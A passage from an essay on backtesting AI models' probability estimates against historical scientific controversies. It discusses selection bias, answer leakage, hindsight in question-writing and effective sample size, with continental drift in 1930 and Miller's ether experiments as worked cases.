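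Statisticians have a standard correction for this, which assumes that among men with the same test result, those who had a biopsy resemble those who did not. The equivalent assumption for a backtest is that among questions to which the model gave 70%, the settled ones resemble the open ones. That assumption fails in the worked example, where the model is right on 82% of one group and 44% of the other. Nobody has recorded everything that determines whether a controversy gets settled, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that researchers can adjust for the causes of selection they have recorded but not for unobserved ones.

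Without such an assumption, the tester can only give limits. The model was right on 56 of the settled questions, so its accuracy on all 100 lies between 56% (if it is wrong on every open question) and 88% (if it is right on every one). That range is too wide to show whether 70% was a good estimate, but it doesn't overstate what the tester knows. The tester can calculate it only by keeping a list of the questions that didn't settle.

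### The same bias in ordinary forecasts

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, studied a simpler version of the problem, in which an event could happen at any time before a deadline. If the event happens, the answer is known early, but otherwise it isn't known until the deadline. Someone who grades the forecasts before then will therefore see too large a share of events that happened.

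Lehmann's example is the 30-year earthquake forecasts for California that the US Geological Survey published in 2008. In 2019 an earthquake of magnitude 7.1 struck an area where the forecast gave less than a 10% chance of one above 6.7. The forecasts look too low if judged by the earthquakes so far, but the areas without such an earthquake can't be scored until 2038.

To isolate the effect, Lehmann simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew each event's exact probability. The forecaster still looked miscalibrated at every check before the last deadline passed. Lehmann then examined 435,259 real forecasts on 2,018 Metaculus questions. Only 35 had deadlines after the data were collected, but including them raised the frequency of "yes" outcomes for the same forecasts by 1.47 percentage points.

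The effect can be much larger when most deadlines are far away. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 41 questions about when AI milestones would occur. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecasters had expected. The author warns that questions with long horizons are more likely to have resolved if the event came early, so these results may not show that forecasters underestimated AI.

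Lehmann's solution is to drop every forecast whose deadline hasn't passed, even if its answer is already known. A controversy has no deadline, so a tester has to create one, for example by asking, as of 1940, what geologists will agree on by 1970.

### When the question gives away the answer

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al.) illustrates logical leakage with a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer has to be "yes", because nobody in 2035 could know yet that it was "no". The paper also gives a question that someone might reasonably have asked in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can tell that the answer is "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

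Paleka and colleagues looked in published forecasting benchmarks for questions whose answers could be inferred from when they resolved. In one benchmark, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in a way that gave away the answer, such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In another, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew when they had resolved. These shares are small, but a few such questions could noticeably improve a model's score at high confidence levels, where even a good forecaster gets some wrong.

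Controversies can also leak their answers in this way. In 1940, astronomers did not know whether any star other than the Sun had planets. They could settle the question by finding one such planet, but they could hardly have checked every star to show that there were none. Given that the question has a graded answer, a model can answer "yes" without using any astronomy.

The issue also comes up in mathematics. Some benchmarks of open problems ask for an object, such as a graph with certain properties, that a program can check. The program can't show that no such object exists. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports that the makers of one such benchmark estimate that 10% to 40% of its problems are unsolvable. Adamczewski's own benchmark accepts a formal proof of either a conjecture or its negation, so nearly all of its questions can be settled either way.

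As a remedy, Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if the tester could verify every possible answer at the time of the test. That rule removes the planets question and the alien one, but a subtler clue remains, which is that people who build tests tend to remember the unpopular theories that won.

Suppose that in 1940 most experts rejected 1,000 different theories, and 50 of these later turned out to be right. A model that gave each one a 5% chance of being right would be perfectly calibrated. A tester then builds a test from the 50 correct theories and 50 of the incorrect ones. The model's 5% now looks far too low, because half the theories in the test are right, and its Brier score is 0.45. A model that ignored the evidence and answered 50% every time would get a better score, 0.25. So the test would reward a model for guessing how the tester chose the questions.

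A vintage model is unlikely to make such deductions unprompted, because its training data probably contains nothing about backtests. But a model can also learn the pattern from other questions in the set. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on questions that other researchers had generated from news articles, giving it only the questions and answer options. On new four-option questions, where guessing gets 25%, it scored up to 80%. It presumably had no information about the events but had learned what sort of thing gets into the news. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, where guessing gets 50%, it scored only 55%.

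A tester could run the same check on a set of controversies. If a weak model trained on half the questions can predict the answers to the other half from their wording alone, the set contains shortcuts. With 100 questions held back, though, guessing would often score between 40% and 60%, so this check would catch only fairly obvious patterns.

### Hindsight in the writing of questions

Knowing how a dispute ended changes how a person sees the evidence that came before. The classic experiments date from 1975 and are described in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then gave probabilities for four possible outcomes. Some students were told no outcome. Others read one extra sentence that named one of the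 four as the true result, and for most of these groups the sentence was false.

Naming an outcome raised the probability readers gave it in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one group, students who read no outcome gave a British victory 34%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Reading that the Gurkhas had won raised the probability of that outcome from 21% to 38%. The odds rose more for outcomes that had seemed less likely.

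The students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who didn't know the outcome gave this fact 4.3. Those who thought the British had won gave it 5.8, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1. A tester who writes a short summary of the evidence on continental drift as of 1940 may similarly give the matching fossils a paragraph and the physicists' objections a sentence. It would be safer to give the model whole documents from the period.

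In Fischhoff's second experiment, the closest to a tester's job, students read the outcome and had to answer as if they didn't know it. Reading the outcome still raised the probabilities they gave it by 9.2 points, not significantly less than when students weren't asked to ignore it. In a third experiment, students had to guess how others who didn't know the outcome had answered, and the effect was 8.7 points. A tester deciding whether a question was contested in 1940 may likewise leave out a real dispute because the answer now seems obvious.

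FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat these results and one successful attempt. The successful attempt repeated the second experiment with 890 people, and the average effect was a substantial 0.60 standard deviations.

The experiments don't directly show which controversies people would choose for a test. But a tester who works from memory will probably start with continental drift and other cases where a lone scientist defied the experts and won. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney's complaint that historians make the existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed". Popular histories of science, where many people learn about old disputes, do the same. A test built from them would have far too many upsets. Zhang and Stadie expect memorised outcomes to improve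 a model's score most on these questions, so the two problems make each other worse.

Hindsight also affects how questions are worded. "Does contaminated water spread cholera?" is a natural way to ask about a dispute of the 1850s, but it singles out the correct explanation from the many that doctors were considering. Someone at the time might have asked whether cholera was contagious at all. Modern terms in a question hint at the answer even more clearly.

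### Choosing questions without knowing the answers

The best protection against hindsight is to choose the questions before anyone knows the answers. It is too late to do that for old controversies, but people at the time sometimes listed open questions for their own purposes. In 1900, for example, the mathematician David Hilbert presented a set of unsolved problems. A tester who uses every item on such a list can't favour the questions whose answers surprised people.

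Two recent studies of mathematics show how much results can depend on the way questions are collected. Jin and colleagues searched 32,944 mathematics papers from March to August 2026 and found 717 records of named open problems in papers that used AI for substantive work. The papers fully resolved 71% of them. Adamczewski began with a fixed list of 492 conjectures, and the best model that attempted the whole list resolved 30%, with a limit of $50 per conjecture. The problems and methods differ in many ways, but mathematicians are also less likely to write a paper about a problem they made no progress on, so a search of papers can miss failures that a fixed list would include.

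Even a fixed list depends on what its compiler found interesting. Adamczewski's conjectures come from a pool of 2,649, from which an AI model picked 500 that it judged interesting, suitable for automated proof and not famous. *FrontierMath Erdős* uses the problems that the curator of an Erdős problems website found most difficult and interesting. Results on such a list may not hold for other kinds of question, but the selection couldn't have been influenced by answers that didn't exist yet.

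Outside mathematics, lists of open problems are rarer, and a tester may have to make one from old journals. One way is to take all the journals in a field for a given year, collect every claim that at least two authors dispute, and draw from these claims at random. The tester looks up how the claims turned out only after drawing them. A collection from the 1920s would still include Wegener's theory, alongside many forgotten disputes.

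A vintage model could collect the questions, since its training text predates the outcome of each dispute, but existing ones may be too weak. A modern model would be more competent but might show the same hindsight as a person. Testers could limit this by requiring every important word in a question to come from the passage that describes the dispute, adapting a rule that TypewriterLM's builders used for training answers.

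Some makers of news-based tests have tried to balance their questions by adding slightly altered versions with the opposite answer. Paleka and colleagues call this a partial fix, because the questions are still too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. One question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. A question about a historical controversy would have the same problem if it mentioned the experiment that later settled the matter.

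Finally, the tester can keep the questions that never settled by changing what the prompt asks. The prompt would ask for the probability that experts agree on side A by 1970, that they agree on side B, and that they reach no agreement. In the worked example, a calibrated model would on average give 56% to agreement on its favoured side, 12% to agreement on the other and 32% to no agreement. Every question would then have an answer, so the tester could grade all 100 and the selection effect would disappear.

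The drawback is that the AI model would be forecasting agreement instead of truth, and those two probabilities can be far apart, as the smoking example showed. Many questions may also remain unsettled. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012) uses a simple model in which a conjecture has about a 1% chance of being proved in any year. At that rate, only 39% of a list would have been proved after 50 years. To reduce the dependence on one deadline, Lehmann suggests asking forecasters how likely the event is in each period. An AI model could likewise give a probability for each decade.

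### How much fifty answers can show

Suppose the tester has chosen the questions well, and the model gives 90% confidence to 50 answers. Chance alone will move its measured accuracy. The usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the probability and n is the number of independent answers. For p = 0.9 and n = 50, this is about 8 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model could easily get anywhere from 82% to 98% right.

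The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but answers to related questions are not. In 1940 one could ask whether the continents had moved, whether South America and Africa were once joined, and whether sunken land bridges explained the matching fossils on either side of the Atlantic. A model would probably get all three right if it accepted continental drift and all three wrong if it rejected it.

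Statisticians handle this by calculating an effective sample size, which is the number of independent answers that would give the same precision. If N questions come in clusters of m, and the correlation between results in the same cluster is r, then

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If 50 questions come in clusters of five with a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the effective number of questions is about 17 and the margin of error grows to about 14 points. A correlation of 0.5 means that once the model gets one question in a cluster wrong, its chance of getting another wrong rises from 10% to 55%. That seems plausible for questions as closely linked as those about drift, though nobody appears to have measured it for controversies.

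Adding questions to the same clusters soon stops helping.

| Questions at 90% confidence | Effective number | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 unrelated questions | 50 | ±8 points |
| 10 clusters of 5 | 17 | ±14 points |
| 10 clusters of 20 | 19 | ±13 points |
| 50 clusters of 5 | 83 | ±6 points |
| 200 unrelated questions | 200 | ±4 points |

With a correlation of 0.5, a cluster is never worth more than two independent questions, however many the tester writes, so ten clusters are worth at most 20. The margins are approximate, especially in small samples near 100%, but the pattern holds. A tester who has covered ten disputes thoroughly would gain more from adding an eleventh than from writing more questions about the first ten.

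Measuring calibration makes the shortage worse, because the tester needs enough answers at each confidence level. Fifty answers at 90% confidence don't show how accurate the model is at 60%. In the earlier worked example, the 68 settled questions made the model look underconfident by 12 points. If those questions were independent, the margin of error for answers given at 70% confidence would be about 11 points, so the gap would only just stand out from chance. If they came in clusters of five, with the same correlation of 0.5, the margin would be 19 points. More questions would shrink the margin but not the 12-point error from selection, so the tester would become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

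Large lists can contain clusters that aren't obvious. Adamczewski found that one mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, had proposed 37% of the 492 conjectures, or about 182. If a model's results on Sun's conjectures were correlated with each other at only 0.05, those 182 would provide only about as much information as 18 independent ones. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), another collection of open problems, rejected candidates that overlapped with problems already included or were special cases of them. This removes the most closely related problems, but it can't remove every shared influence.

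A tester who doesn't know the correlation can use a cluster bootstrap, as Zhang and Stadie do for their own margins of error. A computer draws whole clusters at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It does this thousands of times to see how much the score varies. The tester still has to decide which questions belong together, and with only ten clusters the result would be rough.

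### One history

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman argues that large historical outcomes supply few independent data points, no matter how many questions one asks about them. A developer can have a model predict next year's outcomes for a million workers, and most of those outcomes will be largely independent, but the world economy has only one history, and trade links its parts. Shulman contrasts this with Go, where a computer can play millions of games and learn from each, and says that macroeconomic forecasters could learn far more if they could observe billions of planets with different economies.

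Controversies are probably less linked than economic events. A dispute about salt and blood pressure has little to do with one about the age of the Earth, so a test that drew from many fields could contain many nearly independent questions. But the questions become linked if the model nearly always sides with the majority of experts, because its score across every field will then depend mainly on how often the majority was right in that sample. Grouping the questions by whether the majority was right would reveal this, but grouping them by subject wouldn't.

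Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own as-of date, so that no single event affects all the results. For controversies, a tester might use 1850, 1890 and 1930. Each date would need its own vintage model or safeguards against later knowledge. Some disputes lasted long enough to appear in more than one period, and a tester should count each of these as a single cluster.

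Shulman also argues that training a model on one outcome can spoil test questions about related outcomes, even if those questions never appear in the training set. If developers adjust a model with information up to 2002 until it correctly predicts the 2008 recession, its answers about later unemployment and health will also change, so those questions no longer test anything. Likewise, a model trained on the success of quantum mechanics has a strong hint about whether nuclear weapons are possible.

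Putting the questions in date order only partly solves the problem. It prevents a model from learning about an election before being asked about the primaries. But by the time the model reaches a question from 1960, it has learned from the answers up to 1959. Paleka and colleagues point out that it therefore practises forecasting only a short way ahead.

People can also spoil the questions, to a lesser degree, without any training, by using the answers to choose between prompts or to correct the model's probabilities. A tester who tries twenty prompts on the same controversies and reports the best result has partly fitted the prompt to those controversies. Shulman's plan for finding good rules of reasoning has to avoid this too. The plan is to develop a model's abilities on old data and on procedures for reasoning well, then use the large historical questions to check that it works.

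The questions for that check have to come from separate clusters. If a tester used one question about drift to choose a prompt and another to test it, the second result would look better than it should. With ten clusters of five questions, setting aside four clusters for development would leave 30 questions for the final test. If the correlation were the same as before, those 30 would be worth about ten independent answers, and the margin of error for answers given with 90% confidence would be roughly 19 points.

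## Scientific controversies

Physicists have run something close to a backtest on their own confidence. They usually state how far off a published measurement might be, and later measurements show whether that margin was wide enough. The results give a rough standard for judging a model, because they show how well careful experts judge their own uncertainty on questions much simpler than whether continents move.

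### Error bars on physical constants

*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2002; first published in 1986) compared old values of physical constants with the best values available later. Each old value came with a standard error, the usual measure of how far off a measurement is likely to be. If errors follow a normal distribution, the true value should lie within 2.33 standard errors of the published one 98% of the time. Researchers call the share of true values that fall outside this range the surprise index, and it should be about 2% for well-calibrated scientists.

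Intervals that should have contained the true value 98% of the time missed it for 7% of 306 estimates of the properties of subatomic particles. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the miss rate ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

Measurements of the speed of light from 1875 to 1958 show how this happens. The modern value is 299,792.458 kilometres per second. In 1934 the American physicist Raymond Birge, who compiled recommended values of the constants, suggested 299,776 ± 4. If the 4 is a standard error, the 98% interval runs from about 299,767 to 299,785 and excludes the modern value. *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft from the US Climate Change Science Program, notes that the error bars on the recommended values excluded today's figure for about 25 years. Successive recommendations drew on many of the same measurements, so this is closer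 to one long mistake than to 25 years of separate failures.

Part of the trouble was how physicists treated stray results. Birge divided the observations from one major experiment into good and bad ones and calculated the uncertainty from only the good ones, which gave ± 6. The spread of all the observations was ± 13.3. With the wider figure, today's value is about 1.4 standard errors from that experiment's result instead of three.

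Birge later pointed to another cause, which was that experimenters whose first results are far from the accepted value look for sources of error until their result comes close to it, and then stop. During the Second World War, British engineers who guided bombers by radar found that the official speed of light gave them systematic errors in distance. In 1949 Carl Aslakson, who was using an American radar system for surveying, published a corrected value of 299,792.4 km/s, which is almost exactly right.

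Physicists now often guard against bias in their analysis by adding a hidden offset to their data and removing it only when the analysis is finished. Similarly, the people who decide what a field concluded, and when, for a backtest should do so without seeing the model's probabilities. Otherwise, they may keep checking the cases where the model looks wrong and stop when it looks right.

Henrion and Fischhoff mention two other cases. Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge turned out 15 years later to be off by three standard deviations, because he had relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Six measurements of a quantity in particle physics agreed reasonably well before 1973, but more accurate ones since then have differed from their average by about seven standard deviations. Nobody had found an explanation in the experimental procedures. The agreement among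 the six results would have looked like good evidence to anyone reading the literature in 1972.

Laboratory volunteers do badly at this too. In the studies that CCSP summarises, people gave probability distributions for well-known quantities, such as the distance between two places, and their surprise indices ranged from 5% to 50%. The physicists' range is very similar, although they had instruments and formal methods for estimating error.

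### A larger study

*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) collects 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and comparisons between laboratories. Every quantity had at least five measurements with stated uncertainties. Bailey kept each result as originally published, even if researchers later amended or retracted it, because the original was the best available at the time. A backtest of AI models' confidence also needs to use results as originally published.

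Bailey paired up the measurements of each quantity and calculated

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two results and u₁ and u₂ are their stated uncertainties. If one team reports 100 ± 3 and another 110 ± 4, then z = 10/5 = 2. With accurate uncertainties and normal errors, z should exceed 2 in about 5% of pairs and should almost never exceed 5.

| Type of measurement | Pairs with z above 2 | Pairs with z above 5 | Value of z that covers 95% of pairs |
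|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Seven physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |
| Expected from the normal curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 1.96 |

The main problem is how often very large errors occur. Multiplying every uncertainty by 1.5 or 2 would fix most of the moderate disagreements, but extreme ones would still be far too common. In one comparison of radioactivity in water, a laboratory reported 139,352 ± 0.82 units when the true value was about 31. Better laboratories also make mistakes, though rarer and subtler ones. Germany's national measurement institute once published a value for Newton's gravitational constant that differed from the accepted one by 50 standard errors, and took eight years to find the cause.

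Anyone judging a language model needs to check its very confident answers separately. A model could be well calibrated at 70% and still be wrong far too often at 99.9%, and a test with few answers at that level wouldn't reveal it.

The comparisons between laboratories showed the most disagreement, and they were the only group in which nobody knew what answer to expect. Some of the difference arose because the laboratories included commercial ones. But even when national institutes compared important standards, z exceeded 5 in 6.2% of pairs. Bailey also found that physics results agreed better when they were published close together in time, but found no such pattern in medicine. Physicists seem to be influenced by one another's results or methods, so several recent papers with the same answer may provide less evidence than their number suggests. A language model that counts papers would therefore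 tend to become overconfident.

Removing awkward data can hide extreme errors. An earlier study of particle measurements used nearly the same method but left out the 20% of results that disagreed most with the others, and it found far fewer extreme errors. Similarly, a tester who dropped the controversies that were hardest to grade could make a model's confidence look more accurate than it is.

Bailey's study measures consistency, so it can miss errors that every team shares. Henrion and Fischhoff's comparison with later values is closer to a backtest because it can catch such errors once somebody finds a better method.

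### Why constants are easier to score

A later measurement can also be wrong. *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2018) plots the recommended values of the Planck constant, a basic quantity in quantum physics, from 1941 to 2014. The values converge overall, but several times the error bars of the new value and the old one don't overlap, as in the change between 1950 and 1952. Physicists can't check either value against the true one. Grégis describes how they came to treat accuracy as something they approach over time by correcting errors.

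Later measurements make good answers for scoring because they are usually much more precise. Bailey found that uncertainties in nuclear and particle physics halve about every 15 years. At that rate, a value measured 50 years later would be about ten times as precise. If the old uncertainty is 1 and the new one is 0.1, the expected spread of the difference between the two values is √(1² + 0.1²) = 1.005, so errors in the later value add only half a percent to the spread. Nobody can do a similar calculation for the consensus on a disputed theory, because scientists don't publish an uncertainty for the theories they accept.

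The scientists also stated their confidence numerically at the time. Most people who argued about a theory did not, so a tester can compare a model with the later answer but seldom with the confidence of people who had the same evidence. Similarly, Beauchemin and Staley (2026) point out in *Uncertainty* that many measurement results lack an estimate of their uncertainty, though they argue that investigating the sources of error is worthwhile even when it doesn't produce a number.

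The question also stays the same over time. "How fast does light travel?" meant nearly the same thing in 1875 as in 1958, whereas "Do the continents drift?" had several meanings in 1930, and the answer can depend on which one is meant.

### Continental drift at the end of 1930

The end of 1930 is a natural date for a test on continental drift, because Wegener died that November and Levine and colleagues' talkie-1930 has the same cutoff. Wegener's book had been available in English since 1924, and American geologists had debated the theory at a symposium in New York in 1926. Most geologists in Britain and the United States opposed it, but Alexander du Toit in South Africa, Émile Argand in Switzerland and Arthur Holmes in Britain took it seriously, so the question was clearly contested.

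Wegener's supporters had several kinds of evidence:

- The coasts of South America and Africa look as if they once fitted together.
- Fossils of the same land plants and animals turn up on continents now separated by oceans. They include *Mesosaurus*, a small reptile found in Brazil and southern Africa.
- Rock layers and mountain belts seem to continue from one side of the Atlantic to the other. Du Toit had published a detailed comparison of South America and South Africa in 1927.
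- Ancient ice sheets left traces in South America, southern Africa, India and Australia, including places that are now hot. The traces make more sense if these lands once lay together near the South Pole.

Opponents could explain the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk. Wegener replied that continents consist of lighter rock resting on denser rock, so a bridge the size of a continent could not simply sink. Land bridges also did not explain the matching rocks or the ice. Some opponents accepted that the resemblances were real but thought Wegener had picked the favourable ones, and some thought the coastlines fitted badly.

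The strongest objection to continental drift came from physics. Wegener had suggested that tides and a weak force pushing continents away from the poles might move them. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too small, and argued that continents could not plough through the solid rock of the ocean floor. Holmes replied that heat from radioactivity might drive slow currents in the rock below and carry the continents along. He presented the idea in the late 1920s, but the full paper came out in 1931. A strict cutoff before 1931 therefore excludes the full version of the most promising reply to Jeffreys, although shorter accounts were already in print.

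Some of Wegener's evidence for continental drift was wrong. Measurements of longitude seemed to show Greenland moving west by tens of metres a year, but modern instruments show it moving only centimetres a year. A model that gave continental drift a high probability mainly because of Greenland would get an excellent score even though it relied on a faulty measurement. Reading the model's reasons could reveal this.

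### Writing the question

"Is Wegener's theory of continental drift correct?" would be a poor test question, because the theory included both a claim that the continents had moved and claims about why. Geologists eventually accepted the movement, but not the forces Wegener proposed or the idea that continents plough through the ocean floor. A model could reject the theory as a whole for good reasons and lose points for it.

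A better question in the language of the time would be "Were South America and Africa once joined in a single land mass, and have they since moved apart by more than a thousand miles?" In a separate conversation, the tester would ask the reverse, "Have South America and Africa always lain at about their present distance from each other?" The two probabilities should add up to nearly 100%, but not necessarily exactly, because neither question covers the possibility that the continents could have moved by only a few hundred miles.

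Neither question uses a term from the 1960s or mentions the evidence that settled the matter. That evidence came largely from surveys of the ocean floor, which found bands of rock magnetised in alternating directions, in matching patterns on both sides of underwater ridges. The bands showed that new floor was forming at the ridges and spreading outwards. By the late 1960s this evidence, which even a careful reader in 1930 could not have had, had persuaded most geologists that continents move.

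### How confident a careful reader could have been

One can make the judgement explicit with odds. Start with the odds that a theory this radical is right, then multiply by how much better each body of evidence fits moving continents than fixed ones:

final odds = starting odds × support from the geological matches × effect of the missing force

Suppose a reader in 1930 starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the continents moved, a probability of 10%. The reader thinks the matching rocks, fossils and ice traces are six times as likely if the continents moved as if they didn't, and the failure to find an adequate force is half as likely. The final odds are (1/9) × 6 × (1/2) = 1/3, a probability of 25%.

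These four sets of judgements are illustrations, and other readers could disagree with each number. But none of the sets seems absurd on the evidence of 1930.

| Reader | Starting odds | Geological matches | Missing force | Probability that the continents moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the physics | 1 to 9 | × 4 | ÷ 5 | 8% |
| Gives weight to both | 1 to 9 | × 6 | ÷ 2 | 25% |
| Trusts the field geology | 1 to 9 | × 12 | ÷ 1.5 | 47% |
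| Same, but more open to radical theories | 1 to 3 | × 12 | ÷ 1.5 | 73% |

How much confidence to place in continental drift depends heavily on how far to trust Jeffreys's argument that no known force could move the continents. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was far younger than geologists thought. He was wrong, and the discovery of radioactivity had undermined his calculation by 1930. But physical arguments against strange theories are often right, and a single famous failure doesn't show how often they fail, so Kelvin's error alone is a weak reason to discount Jeffreys's objection.

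The same few geologists collected much of the evidence from fossils, rocks and ice traces, and chose which resemblances to report. If they selected generously in one category, they probably did so in the others. Multiplying the effects of the three categories as if they were independent would soon bring a reader to near certainty, but it could count the same bias three times. Treating all the geological matches as one piece of evidence, as the table does, is a crude way to avoid this.

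A careful model might have given continental drift, the side that won, a probability of 25%. Its Brier score on the question would be (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get for answering 50%. The 25% answer is still defensible, because a quarter of the claims given that probability should turn out true, and continental drift could be one of them.

Miscalibration would show only over many such claims, because even a calibrated model will often give a low probability to an unpopular theory that turns out to be true. If a model gives each of 20 unrelated claims a 25% probability, about five should turn out true. If ten or more did, the tester would have good reason to think the model was too sceptical, since this would happen to a calibrated model only about 1.4% of the time.

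A probability of 95% would be harder to interpret, because it would get a nearly perfect score of 0.0025 even though the 1930 evidence hardly supports so much confidence. The tester should suspect that the model knows the outcome or that it generally favours scientists who challenge the consensus.

### A dispute the majority got right

A case from the same years helps distinguish these possibilities. In the 1920s the American physicist Dayton Miller reported that an instrument on Mount Wilson in California had detected the Earth moving through the ether at about 10 kilometres per second. If correct, the result would have seriously undermined Einstein's theory of relativity. Miller was an experienced experimenter who had made thousands of observations, and he won a prize from the American Association for the Advancement of Science for the work.

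Most physicists still sided with Einstein. By the end of 1930 several other teams had looked for Miller's effect with different instruments and found nothing, but nobody had shown what was wrong with his data. In 1955 Robert Shankland and colleagues reanalysed the observations and attributed the apparent motion mainly to small temperature differences around the instrument.

A question in period terms might be "Has Professor Miller's apparatus at Mount Wilson detected a real motion of the Earth through the ether?" A careful reader could have given this a probability of about 5%. Like Wegener, Miller had many observations that most scientists in his field couldn't fully explain. But others had tried and failed to repeat Miller's central result, while du Toit's fieldwork had strengthened the case for continental drift.

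The two questions together separate different ways of answering.

| Way of answering | Continents moved | Miller was right | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the outsider | 80% | 80% | 0.34 |
| Follows the majority | 5% | 5% | 0.45 |
| Weighs each case | 25% | 5% | 0.28 |
| Declines to judge | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

The model that weighs each case scores better than the two with fixed habits but worse than the one that always gives 50%. With only two questions, one surprise outweighs everything else. The scores also depend on the mix of one upset and one failed challenge. If the majority had been right in eight disputes out of ten, the model that follows the majority would average 0.18 and the one that favours outsiders 0.52, which reverses their order. A tester therefore needs a fair sample of failed challenges.

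### Asking old models for new physics

The best-known proposals for testing AI on past science are about discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. Like any test of discovery, this would not show whether the system's confidence in its theory was appropriate.

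Michael Hla's GPT-1900 is a small working attempt at something similar. According to mhla's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the model has 3.29 billion parameters and can process 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, at once. Hla first trained a base model on older text, then on pre-1900 physics texts with anachronisms filtered out. Later stages trained it to follow instructions and then to make discoveries through reinforcement learning, which strengthens the model's answers that earn a higher reward.

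*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes one of the resulting versions. It was trained to reason about why nineteenth-century physics could not explain certain observations, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later one scored higher.

The score is hard to interpret as a measure of discovery. Hla picked the point in training when the evaluation score peaked, so some of the result may be luck that wouldn't repeat on new problems. There may also be temporal leakage. Hla warns that the standard base model's 22 billion training tokens include some text from after 1900, and version 6 appears to start from that base. Hla built a cleaner base for the other series of models.

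The training causes a larger calibration problem, because in every example the old theory is wrong and the puzzling observation is right. A model could learn that established physics fails whenever somebody reports an anomaly. It would then do well on the photoelectric effect but badly on Miller's ether experiments, where the anomaly came from the instrument.

A tester could turn the exercise into a calibration test by mixing real anomalies with reports that turned out to be mistaken. The model would receive the observations and estimate the probability that the established theory could explain them. Half the reports might be mistaken, or the tester might try to match the proportion of anomalies reported in journals of the time that turned out to be mistaken. GPT-1900 might be too weak to do well, but comparing its probabilities before and after reinforcement learning would show whether training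 it to make discoveries had made it too quick to abandon old theories.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Researchers have tested modern models more extensively on recent experiments. Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced BrainBench in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. Each of its 200 main items has two versions of a neuroscience abstract, one with the real result and one that an expert altered to give a different but plausible result. On average, models picked the real version 81% of the time and human experts 63%, where guessing would get 50%. These were 2023-era models, and current ones are far stronger.

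The researchers measured a model's confidence by how much more probability it assigned to one version than the other. Answers with larger differences were more often correct, so the differences could be used to rank answers by how likely they were to be correct. This does not show that the models were calibrated, because a tester would first have to use a separate set of questions to convert the differences into probabilities of being correct.

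The abstracts also gave the models some help. Scientists write an abstract after they know the result, and may describe the background in a way that leads up to it. Luo and colleagues found that the models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the results, so the models were using the rest of the abstract. This could be because they understood the methods well, or because the background hinted at the result.

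*SciPredict* is a benchmark of 405 prediction tasks from physics, biology and chemistry. Models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts about 20%. The experts were much better at judging which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without doing the experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were.

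That is the reverse of the BrainBench finding, and several differences could explain it. The *SciPredict* tasks were harder, and the models had to rate their own confidence, whereas Luo and colleagues calculated it from the probabilities of the text. A model may have information about which answers are reliable but fail to express it when asked for a rating. A controversy backtest would benefit from recording both measures on the same questions. If text probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones but stated confidence did not, a stated 70% would be a poor guide to accuracy, and the text probabilities would be a better one.

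Each item in the two benchmarks concerns a single experiment, and the data settled it within months or a few years. In the controversy that Wegener started, by contrast, a model in 1930 would have had to weigh rocks and fossils against a physical argument, with no experiment in prospect to decide between them. A model that does well on single experiments might assess each piece of evidence better, but it would still have to judge how much the lack of a mechanism should count against the theory, and experts at the time disagreed about that.

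## Legal questions

Court rulings are useful for these tests because each gives a public answer on a known date. The US Supreme Court, for example, ruled against school segregation on 17 May 1954, and the vote is on record. Most scientific disputes have no such date, and nobody can name the day on which geologists accepted that continents move. The Supreme Court alone issues 50 to 60 rulings a year.

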